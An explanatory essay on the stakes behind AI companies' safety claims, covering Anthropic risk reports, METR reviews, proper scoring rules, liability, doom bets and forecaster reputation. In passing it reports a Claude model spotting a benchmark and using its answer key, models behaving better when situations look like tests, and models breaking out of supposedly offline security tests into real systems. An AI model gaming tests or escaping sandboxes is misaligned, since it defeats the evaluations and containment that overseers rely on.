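# Skin in the game for AI safety claims: reputation, equity, liability and retraction

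## What is a safety claim, and who has something to lose if it is wrong?

A safety claim is any statement about how likely or how severe harm from an AI system is, or about how well some measure prevents that harm. Companies that build AI publish such claims about their own systems, as do some of their employees under their own names and outside organisations that test the systems. Most people who act on safety claims cannot check them, so they often ask instead what the speaker would lose by being wrong. A stake is anything the speaker gains or loses depending on the claim or on what happens afterwards. It can come from a public track record, shares in the company, legal liability or the prospect of having to retract.

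Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives an overall assessment of the catastrophic risks posed by its Claude models, meaning the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. It rated the risk of a model sabotaging the organisation that uses it as "very low but not negligible", and gave the same rating to the risk of a model helping someone make known chemical or biological weapons. It rated the risk of automated research upsetting the balance of power as "very low", and the risk from new kinds of chemical or biological weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic reasoned that because the risks were low, its continued development and release of AI passed a cost-benefit test for society.

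The first party to rely on the claim was Anthropic, the company that made it. Anthropic also expected the general public, major governments and other technology companies to use the model it was assessing, Claude Opus 4.6, and it noted that the report might serve some regulatory requirements. The audience has since grown to include investors, because by late October 2026 Anthropic had filed an S-1, the document a company gives the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

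None of these people can easily find out whether "low" is right. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that users, policymakers, investors and insurers need reliable ways to verify that promised safeguards exist. Publishing more will not meet that need, they argue, because many of the details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. Most outside assessments use only public information. When a developer lets assessors see more, it is usually under a private contract, and the developer can influence the timing, the scope and what gets published. The paper argues for independent audits, and some of its authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have a stake too, but their description of the problem does not depend on their remedy.

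### What it would take to check a claim

Test results are the easiest claims to check, because anyone with the same tasks and the same model could repeat the test. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reported on Claude Mythos 5 ahead of its release. The model was run on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and succeeded on some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier testing. METR also reported that the tasks could not put an upper bound on what the model can do. Results like these fill evaluators' reports and system cards, the documents a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards.

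A test result can mislead when a reader takes it as a claim about ordinary use. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6, while taking a web research benchmark, guessed that it was being tested, identified the benchmark, found the answer key and used it. The paper also gives an example with invented numbers. A model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer claims that the rate in real use is below 10%. If the model's rate of scheming is 20 percentage points lower when a situation looks like a test, the real rate is 25%, and the developer's claim is false even though every figure in the test report is correct.

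More testing of the same sort does not help. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average score cannot reveal a gap between how a model behaves in tests and how it behaves in use. A model that shows some behaviour always in tests and never in use gets the same average, over an even mix of the two, as a model that shows it half the time everywhere. One success is enough to support the claim that a model can do something, but the claim that it rarely does something needs separate evidence about conditions that do not look like a test.

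Statements about safeguards in use can be checked in principle, but mostly by people inside the company. Three corrections Anthropic made in 2026 illustrate this.

- On April 7 it published Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview. Three days later it clarified that its red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat a safeguard) had covered one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system.
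- In its August risk report it disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter that screens what a model is asked and what it answers. It had not noticed the gap earlier, and it changed its previous chemical and biological rating for the worse, according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).
- On July 30 it reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests that were supposed to have no internet access. The count came from a scan of about 141,000 transcripts. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) the number is four, because the first scan had missed a set of transcripts. A wider search of roughly 481 million found no others as bad.

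Someone reading only the published text could not have noticed the missing months or transcripts. Anthropic found the overlooked transcripts while assembling material to share with METR, which is some evidence that outside scrutiny changes what a company learns about itself.

A claim about the probability of future harm is even harder to check. Ratings of "low" risk, which appear in both risk reports and system cards, are claims of this kind. Anthropic gave that rating to overall alignment risk in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In August 2026 the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). No single event can settle whether the February rating was wrong or the world had changed, because a single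 outcome is consistent with both a high and a low probability.

Reviewers of such claims therefore judge the reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research section of the February report and agreed that the risk was very low, but based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests. It found that the report's evidence did not establish the conclusion. A staff survey that Anthropic relied on was too small and coarse, and the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". A safety claim can be correct but badly supported, so a speaker whose claim comes true may deserve little credit for it.

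The last kind of claim is the general assurance, which interviews tend to produce. In September 2026 the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether AI could kill all humans. According to a critic, So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, the closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong is "not all that high". That statement has no number, time limit or definition of "wrong", so no later event could show it to be false. An investor filing can mix all of these kinds of claim, from test results to assurances, and its readers have money at stake.

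### Researchers, evaluators and executives

Researchers run the tests and write much of the analysis. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a forerunner of the risk reports, put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". Four researchers signed its main text, and two more signed the internal review. A researcher who signs a badly wrong claim can lose standing with colleagues outside the company, while one who says something unwelcome can lose influence or a job inside it. Many also hold equity, meaning shares or rights to shares, in the company whose product they are judging.

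The format of the work may matter as well as the pay. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raised the concern that writing a "safety case" (a structured argument that a system is safe) puts researchers in the mindset of arguing for safety. The post gave no data, and neither did a reader who replied that calling the document a risk report would hardly change what people put in it.

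Third-party evaluators depend on credibility and access. An evaluator that approves a model which then causes a disaster loses credibility, and one that offends a developer may lose future access. Anthropic accepted in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, which addresses the financial stake but not the need for access. The terms of access vary a lot. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, and redacted nothing. A few weeks later, METR got far deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority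 of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Executives decide whether to release a model and speak for the company when it is released. They usually hold the most equity, they need customers and investors to stay calm, and regulators or plaintiffs are likely to pursue them first. They also sometimes have a reason to play up danger, because a frightening product impresses people and a warning can support a call for rules that suit the company.

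### Calibration, understatement and overstatement

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Suppose a researcher makes 200 forecasts about AI incidents, giving 100 of them a 2% chance and the other 100 a 20% chance. If 2 of the first hundred happen and 20 of the second, the researcher is perfectly calibrated. If 8 and 35 happen, the stated risks were too low. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because if the first hundred events were independent and each had a 2% chance, eight or more would happen only about once in a thousand tries. Accuracy also requires telling likely events from unlikely ones. A colleague who gave all 200 forecasts an 11% chance would also have been calibrated in the first case, with 22 events in 200, but nobody could have used those forecasts to decide which dangers to worry about.

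The method needs many numerical forecasts, but the most important safety claims are few and stated in words. Even numerical claims about rare events take a long time to test. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1%, the probability of ten years without one is about 90%. If the yearly chance is 5%, that probability is still about 60%. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore favour the lower figure by only three to two.

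A speaker understates a risk by reporting it as lower than their own evidence supports, and overstates it by reporting it as higher. An honest researcher can misjudge a risk without doing either, and a company that understates a risk may be lucky enough to avoid harm. To show understatement, someone has to compare what the speaker said with what the speaker knew.

Outsiders rarely get to compare a company's public and private safety claims, but METR's access in 2026 allowed one such comparison. In its public August report, Anthropic said AI had "not yet" sped up its research by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2 and added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. This is a mild case, because the public sentence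 matched the central estimate and Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low. But a reader of the public sentence would have assumed the speed-up was comfortably below the threshold, when the estimate was very close to it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

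### Skin in the game

The essayist and former options trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb popularised the phrase "skin in the game" with his 2018 book of that name. His principle of symmetry is that whoever takes risks that fall on other people should share the losses as well as the gains. His favourite ancient example is the law of Hammurabi, which prescribed death for a builder whose house collapsed and killed its owner. Among modern cases, he criticises bankers who collected bonuses for years on hidden risks and left taxpayers to cover the losses in 2008. He also applies the principle to forecasts, and would rather know what a forecaster has in their portfolio than what they think.

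The portfolio test needs care when applied to safety claims, because a stake in a developer's success is different from a stake in a claim's accuracy. A trader who bets that a stock will fall loses money if the prediction is wrong. But a researcher who calls a model safe and owns shares in its developer can profit from the claim even if it is false.

An engineer can stand to lose the full value of her shares if her safety claim is wrong and still gain, on average, by understating the risk. Suppose her shares will be worth $1 million if her company launches a product on time, or $800,000 if it delays to fix a fault. She privately thinks launching without the fix has a 10% chance of ruining the company. If she says so, the company delays and she has $800,000. If she says 1%, the company launches, and she has a 90% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of nothing, which averages $900,000. With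 these numbers, honesty would earn her more on average only if she thought the chance of ruin was above 20%. This calculation excludes harm to people who own no shares.

The threat of death gives Hammurabi's builder a strong reason to build a solid house, but no particular reason to tell the buyer about a crack he has decided to live with. Taleb's symmetry acts first on conduct, so equity could make a company's staff more careful in their work but less candid about it. Similarly, an executive who would die in an AI disaster along with everyone else has a strong interest in preventing it, but gains nothing extra from describing the odds correctly. A stake in accuracy has to reward the match between the claim and the outcome, whichever way the outcome goes. Forecasters' scoring rules attempt to do this.

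The four mechanisms tie the speaker to the claim in different ways:

- **Track record.** Someone keeps a public list of a speaker's past claims and sets it against what happened, so that a bad forecaster loses influence. It works only on claims specific enough to score, and "not all that high" is not one of them.
- **Equity.** The speaker owns part of the company and loses money if a disaster sinks it. The same shares lose value if a candid warning delays a product or scares off customers.
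- **Liability.** A court or regulator makes the speaker pay for a false claim, or for the harm that followed. A company can lower that risk by being more truthful, or by saying less.
- **Retraction.** The author or publisher publicly withdraws a claim, or issues a correction that changes part of it. The embarrassment gives people a reason to check before they publish, and a reason to keep quiet about an error they find later.

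## When does a personal stake make an honest risk estimate the best one to give?

A stake in accuracy needs a rule for calculating a payment from the forecast and the outcome, and some natural rules reward dishonesty. Suppose a forecaster pays $1 for every percentage point between her forecast and the outcome, which counts as 100% if the event happens and 0% if it doesn't. She believes a risk is 10%. If she says so, she pays $90 one time in ten and $10 the other nine times, an average of $18. If she says zero, she pays $100 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, an average of $10. Although she pays for every point of error, she minimizes her average payment by forecasting zero whenever she thinks an event is less likely than not.

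A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she actually believes. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) classes it as strictly proper, meaning that every dishonest report has a worse expected score than the honest one.

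### The Brier score

A speaker believes the probability of a harm is p and reports it as q. She pays K(1 − q)² if the harm occurs and Kq² if it doesn't, where K sets the size of the penalty in dollars. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) uses the same rule without the K, and gives the example of a forecaster who thinks an event is 60% likely. Her expected penalty is 0.24 if she reports 60% and 0.33 if she reports 90%.

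In general the expected penalty is

K[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²].

The derivative of the expected penalty with respect to q is 2K(q − p). This is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the speaker minimizes the expected penalty by reporting honestly (q = p), whatever they believe.

The expected penalty is Kp(1 − p) + K(q − p)². The speaker can't avoid the first term, and the second is the extra loss from reporting q when they believe p. Because that loss depends on the square of the gap, small lies cost almost nothing. With K = $100,000, a speaker who believes 10% loses an extra $10 on average by reporting 9%, and an extra $250 by reporting 5%. A fairly small outside interest can therefore change the report substantially.

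### Adding shares and a fine

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how far a personal stake makes an honest risk estimate the best one for a speaker to give. It is not a published result or a finding about real people. The model assumes that the speaker cares only about her average payoff in money, has a definite probability in mind, and can't change the risk by talking about it. It also assumes that everyone can see whether the harm happened and that somebody collects the penalties.

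Let the speaker own shares that lose value in proportion to the risk she reports, at a rate of S dollars for going from 0 to 100%. This adds Sq to her expected cost, and the derivative becomes 2K(q − p) + S. Setting it to zero gives

q = p − S/(2K).

With p = 0.10, K = $100,000 and S = $10,000, she reports 5%. Each percentage point she reports costs her $100 in share value, so lowering her estimate from 10% to 5% saves her $500 and costs her only $250 in expected score. Real holdings in AI companies can be worth far more than these sums.

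The formula lowers every estimate by five percentage points. A speaker who believes 30% reports 25%, which would still alarm her listeners, but everyone who believes 5% or less reports zero. Listeners therefore never hear about small probabilities, which matter a great deal when the harm is a catastrophe. A larger K shrinks the gap, but K would have to be $5 million to reduce it to a tenth of a point.

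Now add a fine for understating. If the harm occurs, there is a chance d that a court or regulator makes the speaker pay L(1 − q), so the fine is larger the lower her report was. The expected fine is dpL(1 − q), and the best report becomes

q = p + (Ldp − S)/(2K).

With L = $300,000 and d = 0.5, the speaker who believes the risk is 10% now reports 12.5%. At p = 0.01 the formula gives −3.25%, but a probability can't be negative, so she reports 0%.

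| Speaker believes | Reports with the score only | Reports with score and shares | Reports with score, shares and fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 5% | 0% | 3.75% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 15% | 30% |

With these numbers, the fine offsets the incentive from the shares only if the speaker believes the risk is about 6.7%. If she believes it is lower, she understates it, and if she believes it is higher, she overstates it. A regulator could make a speaker who believes 1% report honestly by raising L to $2 million, but a speaker who believes 10% would then report 55%. This happens because a high report costs the shareholder the same amount whether or not the harm occurs, while the fine applies only if it does, so the expected fine grows with p. The regulator would need to know p to set the right fine, but p is what it wanted the speaker to reveal.

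A better solution is to cancel the speaker's interest. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) imagined a mayor who asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or hire a banquet hall whose owner is related to the forecaster. An ordinary scoring rule can leave the forecaster with a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. Boutilier proved that the mayor can guarantee that honesty is the forecaster's best policy only if she pays him by a proper scoring rule and deducts whatever he gains from her decision.

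In the model with shares, this means paying the speaker $100 for each point of risk she reports, which makes her honest at every level of p. Selling her shares would do the same. But setting the payment requires knowing how big her interest is. If the estimate of S is wrong by $2,000, the report is wrong by one point. More generally, Boutilier found that when the decision maker knows the expert's interest only roughly, the payment can limit misreporting but can't eliminate it.

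Some people also dislike large losses more than the model assumes. A speaker who honestly reports 10% pays $81,000 if the harm occurs and $1,000 if it doesn't, whereas a report of 50% costs her $25,000 either way. If she dislikes large losses, she will move her report towards 50%, and so overstate a small risk. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) confirms that the quadratic rule is not proper for such people. Adjusting the rule to suit them requires knowing how risk-averse they are.

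Shares can add to this effect. A cautious speaker whose shares would become worthless in a disaster may report a higher risk, so that she pays a smaller penalty if the disaster happens. Armantier and Treich (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs*, studied financial stakes of this kind in theory and in an experiment, and found complex distortions in what people report.

A rule that makes honesty optimal doesn't guarantee honest answers. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested a rule that rewards people with chances of winning a prize, which is meant to make honesty optimal even for the risk-averse. In the working-paper version, they reported that when they explained the incentives clearly, participants gave wrong answers more than 40% of the time and only 15% were consistently truthful. Participants told the truth most often when the experimenters withheld the numbers behind the incentives. The experimenters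 had given participants the probability they were asked to state, so the wrong answers can't have come from confusion about what they believed.

### When nobody is left to pay

The model also assumes that the speaker can pay. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court could award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that such a party treats any liability above its assets as if it were equal to its assets. Someone with $30,000 worries as much about a possible $30,000 judgment as about a $100,000 one. An electricity company worth $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose only the $100 million.

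Shavell compared strict liability, under which a party pays for any harm it causes, with a negligence rule, under which it pays only if it was careless. Under strict liability, a party with few enough assets takes no care at all. The problem is smaller under negligence, because taking proper care frees a party from liability altogether instead of merely making an accident less likely.

Shavell was writing about care, but a limit on assets can also stop a scoring rule from rewarding honesty, and more abruptly. Suppose the speaker who believes 10%, with K = $100,000 and no shares, has $30,000. If the harm occurs, she owes $81,000 after an honest report and $100,000 after a report of zero, but she can pay only $30,000 either way. If it doesn't occur, the honest report costs her $1,000 and a report of zero costs her nothing, so her best report is zero. She would need more than $90,000 for honesty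 to be cheaper on average.

A catastrophe is the extreme case of this problem. If no one can penalise the speaker afterwards, because the courts have stopped working or everyone is dead, the term K·p(1 − q)² disappears from her expected penalty. The remaining term, K(1 − p)q², is smallest at q = 0. Even a speaker who is 99% sure of disaster therefore minimises her expected penalty by reporting no risk, whether or not she owns shares. Raising K doesn't help, because K now multiplies only the penalty for a false alarm. If there is a one-in-ten chance that someone can still collect the penalty after a catastrophe, the speaker who believes the risk is 10% does best by reporting about 1.1%.

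The opposite distortion appears when a forecaster cares only about the outcome that would be scored soon. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) quotes a top-1% user of the forecasting site CSET-Foretell who was predicting whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook under antitrust law by January 2025. A lawsuit would earn him a lot of points, but the question could resolve as "no" only years later, and he wrote that he probably wouldn't care about his score by then. The other term, (1 − p)q², had disappeared for him, so his best report was 100%.

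### Bets on the end of the world

A bet on human extinction can avoid the same flaw if the optimist pays first, since a pessimist who turned out to be right couldn't collect afterwards. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects AI to kill everyone. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) announced a second bet on similar terms with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and will owe $500 on the same date.

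Paying the pessimist first gives him money he can use before the doom he predicts. But the deal is also a loan, so whether he should accept depends on interest rates as well as his belief in doom. Doubling in 13 years is a return of about 5.5% a year above inflation. A borrower who could earn more than that elsewhere would profit from the 2017 bet even if he thought doom impossible. If he could earn only 3%, he would profit on average only if he put the chance of doom above about 27%. For the 2026 bet, which doubles in less than four years, the figure is about 44%. So at a 3% return, someone who gives AI a 20% chance of killing everyone by 2030 should turn down both bets. At best, accepting one shows that a person's probability is above some threshold, which depends on their finances.

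*You can't really bet on doom* describes the pessimist's side as a chance to have fun with the money before repaying it, which would also appeal to anyone who strongly prefers money now to money later. The optimist has to trust the pessimist to repay. The pessimist may be unable to do so if he spends the money on what he expects to be his last years, but he gets little out of the bet if he saves it. Caplan says he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the time left. This is weak evidence of insincerity, because heavy borrowing is a bad idea for anyone who thinks survival is fairly likely, and few lenders would offer the money on those terms.

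People may also bet for the publicity. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, the optimist guessed that the yearly risk of extinction was one in ten million. Colbourn thought that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom. Two people that far apart could have agreed on almost any odds. In the post's comments, Colbourn said that he cared about the signal the bet sent as well as the money, and that he had offered to bet up to $250,000. A large bet made to send a signal shows conviction but doesn't reveal the bettor's probability.

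### Paying in advance

Turning the Brier penalty into a deposit can apply the same idea to safety claims. A speaker who reports a 10% risk pays $81,000 up front and gets $80,000 back if the harm doesn't occur. One who reports zero risk pays $100,000 and gets all of it back in that case. The penalties are the same as before, but collecting them early prevents the speaker from escaping them by going bankrupt in the disaster.

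This works for a disaster that ruins a company and leaves other people alive, but much less well for extinction. A speaker who expects to die in the catastrophe loses only what she could have done with the extra $19,000 beforehand, and in every future where she survives to use the refund, reporting zero risk gets her a larger one. Deposits also silence people who can't afford them. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, similarly argues that asset requirements can undesirably keep poorer parties out of dangerous activities. A university researcher or a small evaluator would stop making safety claims long before a large AI company did.

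Compulsory insurance would spread the cost and give an insurer, with its own money at stake, a reason to estimate the risk well. Shavell's 1986 paper showed that the effect on safety depends on what the insurer can observe. If the premium reflects how careful the customer is, the customer takes proper care. If it doesn't, full cover can make the customer less careful. For example, a power company worth $200 million with a $1 billion policy might skip safety inspections that it would have paid for with its own assets exposed. An AI developer's insurer would have the same trouble checking safeguards as everybody else, and in a large enough catastrophe it couldn't pay all the damages either.

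### Scoring near misses and intermediate events

Another fix is to score claims about events that people will survive. For example, a developer could forecast how often its models will break out of a test environment in the next year. Such events are more common than catastrophes, so scores accumulate faster, and the speaker will still be around to be penalized for a bad forecast. These forecasts also remain more useful under the shareholder's bias. If the bias takes five percentage points off a 20% forecast, listeners still have a usable number, but it would reduce a 2% forecast to zero.

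A speaker who is scored on her near-miss forecasts may still have an incentive to understate the overall risk, and she can do so by understating the chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe, which nobody can check. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance of a serious near miss and a one-in-ten chance that it becomes a catastrophe, which makes 2% overall. A scoring rule can keep her honest about the 20%. But if she says that only one near miss in a thousand would become a catastrophe, her overall estimate falls to 0.02%, and no score will reveal that she understated it.

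How much an intermediate event reveals about extinction can be partly measured. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, about what would change their minds on AI causing human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how far each result would shift their own forecasts. The best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths that met an ineffectual response, scored 6.34% on a scale where 100% is the most information a question could carry. The most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites all scored below 0.3%. Choosing questions carefully evidently helps a lot, though eight people is a small sample, and even the best question would leave them with nearly all their uncertainty.

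Forecasters who score well on nearer events may not be more reliable about distant ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* re-examined a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about threats to humanity. On the 38 questions with known answers, forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of the long-term risks. The finding is provisional, because many of those questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, but lists extending them to long-range questions as an open problem.

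Someone also has to count the near misses, and often only the developer can. Anthropic's first scan missed one of four break-ins by its models. If a developer lost money for every near miss above its forecast, it would have a reason to scan less thoroughly. Bettors can avoid this by choosing an outcome that no developer has to report. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes his $5,000 bet on whether world output will have changed dramatically by the end of 2044. But Caplan himself judges whether a large enough change is plausible; official figures don't settle the bet. The bet is also a poor measure of danger, because Karnofsky suspects that AI's economic effects will be dramatic but doesn't know whether they will be good or bad.

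### Scoring forecasters against one another

The remaining proposal scores forecasts without using the outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, divided forecasters into separate groups and rewarded each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. The organiser can pay as soon as the forecasts are in, so the method works even for an event that no one survives. If each forecaster expects the others to try hard to forecast accurately, the best way to predict their forecasts is to do the same.

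A test of the idea recruited 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities a few weeks ahead, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on the Brier score and another for prizes based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters. A third group had no reward for accuracy. On the main measure, the two rewarded groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the Brier group did slightly better. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that the test differed somewhat from the method itself, because participants were predicting a panel of proven forecasters rather than a group of their peers. Good forecasters also have a record on questions like these, but not on extinction.

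The 2022 tournament tried something similar on extinction. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the superforecasters best at predicting other people's forecasts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. It may be that people who understand their opponents' arguments are right to worry less. But people with unusual views may also find ordinary opinion harder to predict, which would produce the same pattern even if their views were correct.

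Karger and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters may collude, make little effort or copy a bias they expect in others. The problem would be especially bad if every member of a panel worked for the same company and owned the shares in the model above. Each would do best by reporting five points less than she expects from the others. If they all expect 10%, they all report 5%, and once they expect 5%, they report zero. Zero is the only number at which nobody wants to go lower, whatever the panel privately believes. The organiser can prevent this by scoring the employees against outsiders who own no shares.

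Outsiders, however, lack the employees' information. Karger and colleagues considered a forecaster who has read something the other team may have missed. They argued that large teams solve this problem, because if each of 50 opponents has a 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. This doesn't work for a confidential test result, which outsiders have no chance of finding. If an employee has seen a model do something alarming, and her reward depends on matching the forecasts of people who haven't, she does best by forecasting as if she hadn't seen it.

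## Does a public track record make people's risk claims more accurate?

Reputation works as a stake because people remember whether someone's past claims turned out to be right, and they use that to decide whom to believe, hire or fund. A researcher who has made several good calls gets a hearing for her next one, but a researcher who was badly wrong may lose a grant or a job offer. Nobody has to draw up a contract or collect a penalty, so reputation is much easier to set up than a scheme of deposits and fines.

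Under a scoring rule such as the Brier score, a forecaster knows in advance the penalty for an error of each size. But an audience judges her afterwards, mostly to work out whether she has good information, which isn't quite the same as how close her forecast came. An honest forecast can therefore hurt her career.

### Looking well informed

In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) model forecasters who care only about seeming well informed. The forecasters all start with the same rough expectation of some number, such as economic growth, and each also has private evidence of uncertain quality. They don't care what anyone does with their forecasts, so any dishonesty comes only from wanting to look good.

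Suppose most people expect 10 serious AI security incidents next year, and a researcher's private evidence points to 20. If she trusts the common view and her own evidence equally, her honest forecast is 15. An audience that believes she is being honest can work out from this forecast that her evidence pointed to 20. But she expects about 15 incidents, so she expects evidence pointing to 20 to look inaccurate once the year is over. She would rather have the audience think her evidence pointed to 15, and she can give that impression by forecasting 12.5, halfway between 10 and 15.

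In general, if a researcher's honest forecast goes a fraction w of the way from the common view to her private evidence, the forecast that most helps her reputation goes only w² of the way. She will therefore understate the risk if she has alarming evidence and works among people who think AI is safe, and overstate it if she has reassuring evidence and works among people who expect disaster.

An audience that knows about the shading will correct for it, which gives her a reason to change her forecast again. Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that no stable arrangement exists in which the audience learns everything she knows. Vaguer communication can be stable, and in their simplest case the forecaster says only "high" or "low". If the common view in the example has a standard deviation of five incidents, listeners should take those words to mean about 13 and 7. The forecasts are then right on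 average, but listeners can't tell whether her evidence pointed to 11 or to 30. Ratings such as "low" and "very low" in AI risk reports have the same defect, although companies may have other reasons for preferring words to numbers.

Competition for a single prize has the opposite effect. If only the closest forecaster wins, forecasters have a reason to move away from the crowd, because anyone who is right there shares the prize with fewer rivals. With very many contestants, the researcher in the example would forecast about 16.2. Press attention works like such a prize when it goes to the one person who "called it". Ottaviani and Sørensen note that recent studies of real forecasts fit the contest better than the shading, because forecasters' errors tended to be in the same direction as their departures from the common view.

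Seniority seems to matter too. Forecasters who know they are good have a reason to exaggerate their disagreement with the consensus, because good forecasters stray further from it. Kubik, Solomon and Hong (1998), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that older stock analysts departed further from the consensus than younger ones. In later work, Hong and Kubik found that young analysts were more likely than older ones to leave the profession after bold or inaccurate forecasts. A junior safety researcher with an unusual view may be in a similar position.

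*Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, tested the theory in a laboratory, where some people made reports and others judged how well informed the reporters were. As the theory predicts, reporters told the truth more often when the outcome was more uncertain beforehand, because they had less reason to go along with a weak common view. They also behaved in some ways the theory didn't predict, so the exact figures in the example deserve little weight.

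In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, forecasters do best by reporting honestly if their audience commits in advance to judging them only by the size of their errors. An audience can make that commitment by publishing a scoring rule, but there is no such commitment when forecasters are judged through gossip or by hiring committees and newspapers.

### Fame, careers and accuracy

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of whether prominent experts are accurate. In the 1980s he noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going, and wondered what the word "expert" could mean in that case (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Over about two decades he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. A typical question had three possible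 answers, for example that a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same.

Tetlock reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the average expert was about as accurate as random guessing, and that simple rules that extended recent trends did better. The experts journalists consulted most were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues. He thought people with one big idea and few doubts made better broadcast guests, although fame may also make people overconfident.

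Hardly anyone was scoring pundits' predictions at the time, so this doesn't prove that reputation fails, though it is often taken as proof. Journalists couldn't see who was accurate, so they rewarded confidence. When Tetlock later ran large tournaments with regular scoring, he found a small group who forecast well, and about 70% of these "superforecasters" kept their standing from one year to the next. Scoring can therefore identify skilled forecasters, at least on questions about world events that resolve within months.

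Stock analysts are a harder test because their employers can check their earnings forecasts against the figures companies soon publish. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed about 12,000 analysts at some 600 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. They had no data on pay, so they looked at which analysts moved to more or less prestigious houses.

Extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move up, and extremely inaccurate ones were about 62% more likely to move down. But among equally accurate analysts, those who issued a large share of forecasts above the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. Hong and Kubik's explanation is that optimists help a brokerage house promote stocks, which brings in banking business and trading commissions.

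Two further results support that explanation. When analysts covered companies whose shares their own firm was selling to investors, inaccuracy hurt their careers less and optimism did more to protect them. Accuracy also mattered less to their careers during the stock boom of 1996 to 2000 than in the decade before. A case widely covered in the press at the time was Merrill Lynch's replacement of Jonathan Cohen with Henry Blodget, who, unlike Cohen, was happy to accept managements' optimistic projections. After the internet stocks Blodget had championed collapsed, Merrill assigned him to cover Microsoft, a coveted job.

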